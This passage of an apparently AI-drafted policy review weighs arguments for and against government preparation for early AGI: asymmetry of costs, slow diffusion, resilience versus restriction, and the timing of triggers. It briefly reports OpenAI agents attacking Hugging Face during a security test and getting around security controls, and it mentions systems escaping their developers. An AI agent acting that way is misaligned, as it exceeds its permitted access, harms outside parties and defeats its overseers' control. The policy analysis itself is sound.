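Sarma and colleagues describe the argument from asymmetry. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments haven't prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that started in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring. Those are useful whenever AGI arrives, so the loss is small. (Language models did most of the drafting of this RAND review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. It is a better source for arguments like this one than for figures.)

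National security officials already plan for unlikely crises, partly because they don't get to choose which ones happen. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad before the attacks of September 2001, and that Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back. In a commentary, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, likewise argues that uncertainty about AGI doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions against the worst outcomes while there is still time.

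The asymmetry can be written as a simple rule. Suppose preparing wastes an amount O if AGI doesn't arrive early, and brings a net gain of U if it does. With a probability p of early arrival, preparing is worthwhile when

p × U > (1 − p) × O, or p > O / (O + U)

If the gain from preparing when AGI arrives early is nine times the waste when it doesn't, preparing makes sense at any probability of early arrival above 10%. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 3% chance of AGI by January 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives 28%, so he should prepare for that date and they shouldn't. If the gain is 99 times the waste, the threshold falls to 1% and both should prepare. When the gain is large enough relative to the waste, the disagreement about dates doesn't change whether to prepare.

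That also worries the critics. Sarma and colleagues, who present the critics' case too, warn that someone can defend every additional safety expense by pointing to a possible catastrophe. This is a fair complaint about careless versions of the argument, which count all the harm AGI might do. U should include only the harm that one particular measure would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early AGI has a 10% chance of arriving and would do $10 trillion of harm. A first testing office that prevents 1% of the harm is worth $10 billion. A tenth office that prevents only 0.005% is worth $50 million, so a government shouldn't pay $1 billion for it. In practice nobody can estimate these percentages well, so the tenth office's supporters can always claim that it is as valuable as the first.

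Premature regulation is a bigger problem for the argument. Large companies can afford the lawyers and paperwork that new rules require, but start-ups often can't, so strict rules can protect the leading companies. Rules may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions never attempted as a result. Some rules could make an early AGI more dangerous, for example by stopping a power company from using AI to find flaws in its own software. In that case U is negative, and no probability of early arrival can justify the rule.

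Planning for AGI also takes attention from other subjects, which critics can object to even if AGI is near. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about what AI is already doing to society. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praised the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan, arguing that the term has no clear definition and doesn't help with the main decisions about AI.

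### Whether AI will spread slowly

The best-known argument against emergency planning is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but took decades to do it. They argue that even if new AI methods are invented suddenly, companies will be slow to develop products from them and people will be slow to adopt those products.

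Narayanan and Kapoor base their case partly on about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

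Kokotajlo's team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. AI companies, governments and armed forces are the users who matter most to the team's forecast. An AI company can use its newest model for AI research immediately, so slow adoption by everyone else wouldn't delay the self-improvement that the team expects to begin within two to ten years.

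The two sides' figures measure different things, since a doctor who consults ChatGPT once a week counts fully in one side's figures and hardly at all in the other's. Both predictions could come true, since AGI could exist long before it spreads through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods could improve suddenly, but say their argument would still hold because they expect benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment.

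This claim looks weaker for cyberattacks than it did in 2025. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an investigation that METR published in August. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, not serving customers, so the attack didn't depend on anyone adopting a new product. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect gradual changes in employment, but it is much less reassuring about deliberate misuse or systems that escape their developers' control.

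Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for AGI. They describe what they consider the median outcome and don't look beyond it. The AI Futures Project guesses that the two expect more radical change in 50 to 100 years. It argues that some preparation would still be worthwhile, since people today wish earlier generations had used fewer antibiotics and built more houses. That argument supports starting projects with long lead times, but not emergency measures.

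### Policy based on uncertain probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments should act on probabilities of disaster. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they explain that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by using a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Human extinction caused by AI has no precedent and no reliable model, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave answers between 0.25% and 12% for extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

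A forecaster's good track record isn't enough to justify their estimates of very unlikely events. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave an answer below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would still take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with confidence. They conclude that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a number it can't justify to those who reasonably disagree.

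Less of this criticism applies to AGI dates. The scoring problem concerns very rare events, while the disputed chances of AGI by 2050 are mostly well above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones in principle, and think such forecasts need less justification when used to support modest measures such as preparing for economic disruption. They say that a sound forecast of 96% for human-level AI by 2040 would make managing its arrival a global priority. Metaculus users had given that figure, but for a system that passes graduate exams, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a poor guide to whether it can do real work. Their point about similar past events still applies, since forecasters have to choose which inventions to compare with AGI.

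AI Futures Project objects that forecasters also disagree about the risk of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as less speculative. The middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The team also recalls that in early 2020 some commentators dismissed warnings of a COVID-19 pandemic because they relied on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. Like Ord's example of the mayor beside the volcano, this episode is meant to show that being unsure of a danger doesn't justify ignoring it. But one pandemic doesn't show how often such warnings come true, and the team itself mentions a false alarm, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet.

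A reader of the 2024 essay objected more simply that if nobody can forecast these risks, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would make the risks worse. This seems right. It leaves them with the principle that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify it first, which someone could hold whatever date they gave for AGI.

### Resilience or restriction

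Instead of restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and making damage less likely after a shock. They describe three kinds of policy that they think would help whatever happens with AI:

- strengthening institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building expertise in government, funding research on risks and requiring developers to be more open
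- setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.

They also favour openly released models and more competition between developers. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so governments should be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the alternative nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It includes licences for developers, bans on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and controls on chip exports. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would therefore have to become steadily harsher to keep working. They also recall that the US government tried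 to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later dropped those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

A delay of a few months could still be useful if people spend it repairing weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that tests before release can give defenders time to prepare. They want the government to help find flaws in the software used by hospitals, schools and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But they concede that governments have invested too little in this work, because it requires legislators, agencies and many other organisations to act together. Resilience therefore takes a long time to build, which is a serious problem if AGI arrives early.

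Both sides can cite the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI failed to contain its own agents. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, so defences outside OpenAI mattered.

People who expect a loss of control consider resilience inadequate. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, arguing that resilience is no use if humans are extinct. AI Futures Project is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, whom it describes as perhaps 75% allies. It shares their support for transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, but disagrees that spreading AI more widely would help governments respond. It points out that after a terrorist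 attack, a government can impose financial sanctions more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

### Sorting measures by date

Since the two sides agree on so much, an obvious compromise is to start with measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a forum on such "no-regrets" actions in the US Capitol in September 2025, according to the Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). Sarma and colleagues go further and sort policies by what should trigger them. The table adds a concrete measure for each class.

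| Class | Example | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Useful under any date | A permanent government team that tests new AI models | Now |
| Dependent on a date | Strict safety requirements designed for AGI within a few years | Only if the government accepts the early date, with regular reviews |
| Tied to a capability | Limiting access to a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen | When tests reveal the capability, before release |
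| Tied to economic effects | More generous unemployment insurance | When job losses appear, using laws and funds prepared earlier |
| Continuous | Public funding for AI research and training | All the time, whatever the forecasts |

The sorting exposes hidden assumptions. The seemingly cautious choice to wait and see what happens to jobs, for example, assumes that change will be slow. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI could automate so much office work at once that workers would have no comparable jobs to retrain for.

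People can also describe whatever they already want as "useful under any date". CNAS (2026) recommends tracking progress towards AGI and cushioning its effects on society, which most people in this dispute could accept. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops it first. That is hard to call a no-regrets measure, because China might speed up its own work if it learned of such plans, and the forecast of a race would then help to cause one.

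Supporters of rapid development may have their own reason to back the less controversial measures. A paper from RAND argues that a country's gains from AI depend on what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing risk well could give it a competitive advantage.

### Whether triggers leave enough time

A trigger lets a government postpone a costly measure until there is evidence that it is needed. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering the longer timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. But people then have to measure the capability, agree on a response and carry it out while AI keeps improving.

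Suppose a measure is triggered when AI completes a project that would take a person two weeks, or 80 working hours. Publishing the result takes two months, passing a law takes six, and building what the law requires takes a year. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double five times in those 20 months. By the time the measure is ready, AI will be able to complete projects of about 2,560 hours, well over a year's work. With a doubling time of seven months, the figure is about 580 hours, or three and a half months' work.

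Recent events suggest that this problem already arises in practice. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as "High" risk for cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at the more serious "Critical" level, and two days later began releasing the model with its most dangerous capabilities restricted. Seven months is long enough to tighten access to a model but too short to train inspectors or repair a country's hospital software.

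Another suggested sign is AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would pass 50% in about February 2027. Leading work under supervision isn't the same as automating it, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so AI might reach the threshold later. But a government that begins preparing only when the share reaches 50% may have very little time.

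The practical answer is to split measures into a slow part and a fast part. Parliament can pass a law, fund an agency and train its staff beforehand, leaving only a quick decision for when the trigger comes. This works for extra unemployment insurance and for pre-release testing with the power to delay a launch. An eight-year training programme for inspectors would take too long if it began at the trigger, so it has to start earlier, based on a forecast.

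Sarma and colleagues advise against making triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that experts meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People also dispute what each milestone means once AI reaches it. The advice is sensible, but a government that promises only to reassess may do so and then take no action. Firm promises can also fail. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

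### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these measures. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. An employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also called for slower development.

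Three days after Amodei's essay, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Later that month, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

Amodei's case depends partly on timing. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and someone who expected this to take decades would see much less reason to hurry. OpenAI paused training in August and September after incidents in which its agents attacked or got around security controls, and someone who expects AGI in 2060 could support those pauses just as easily as someone who expects it soon. The call for an international ban is based mostly on a judgement that extinction is likely.

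According to press reports, neither Trump nor Zuckerberg based his refusal on a later date for AGI. Trump's refusal was about what government should be willing to hold back, which is a matter of values. Zuckerberg's example implied that each company can judge its own models, which is partly a factual claim that further incidents could test. A serious accident might change their positions, but a better forecast probably would not.

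Companies that support a coordinated slowdown may be acting partly out of self-interest, since a slowdown would tend to keep the leading companies ahead. Critics of early regulation fear that it would give incumbents this advantage. But Musk's company wasn't clearly in the lead, so self-interest doesn't explain all the support.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Narayanan and Kapoor say both sides of the expert debate accept auditing, among other measures. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.
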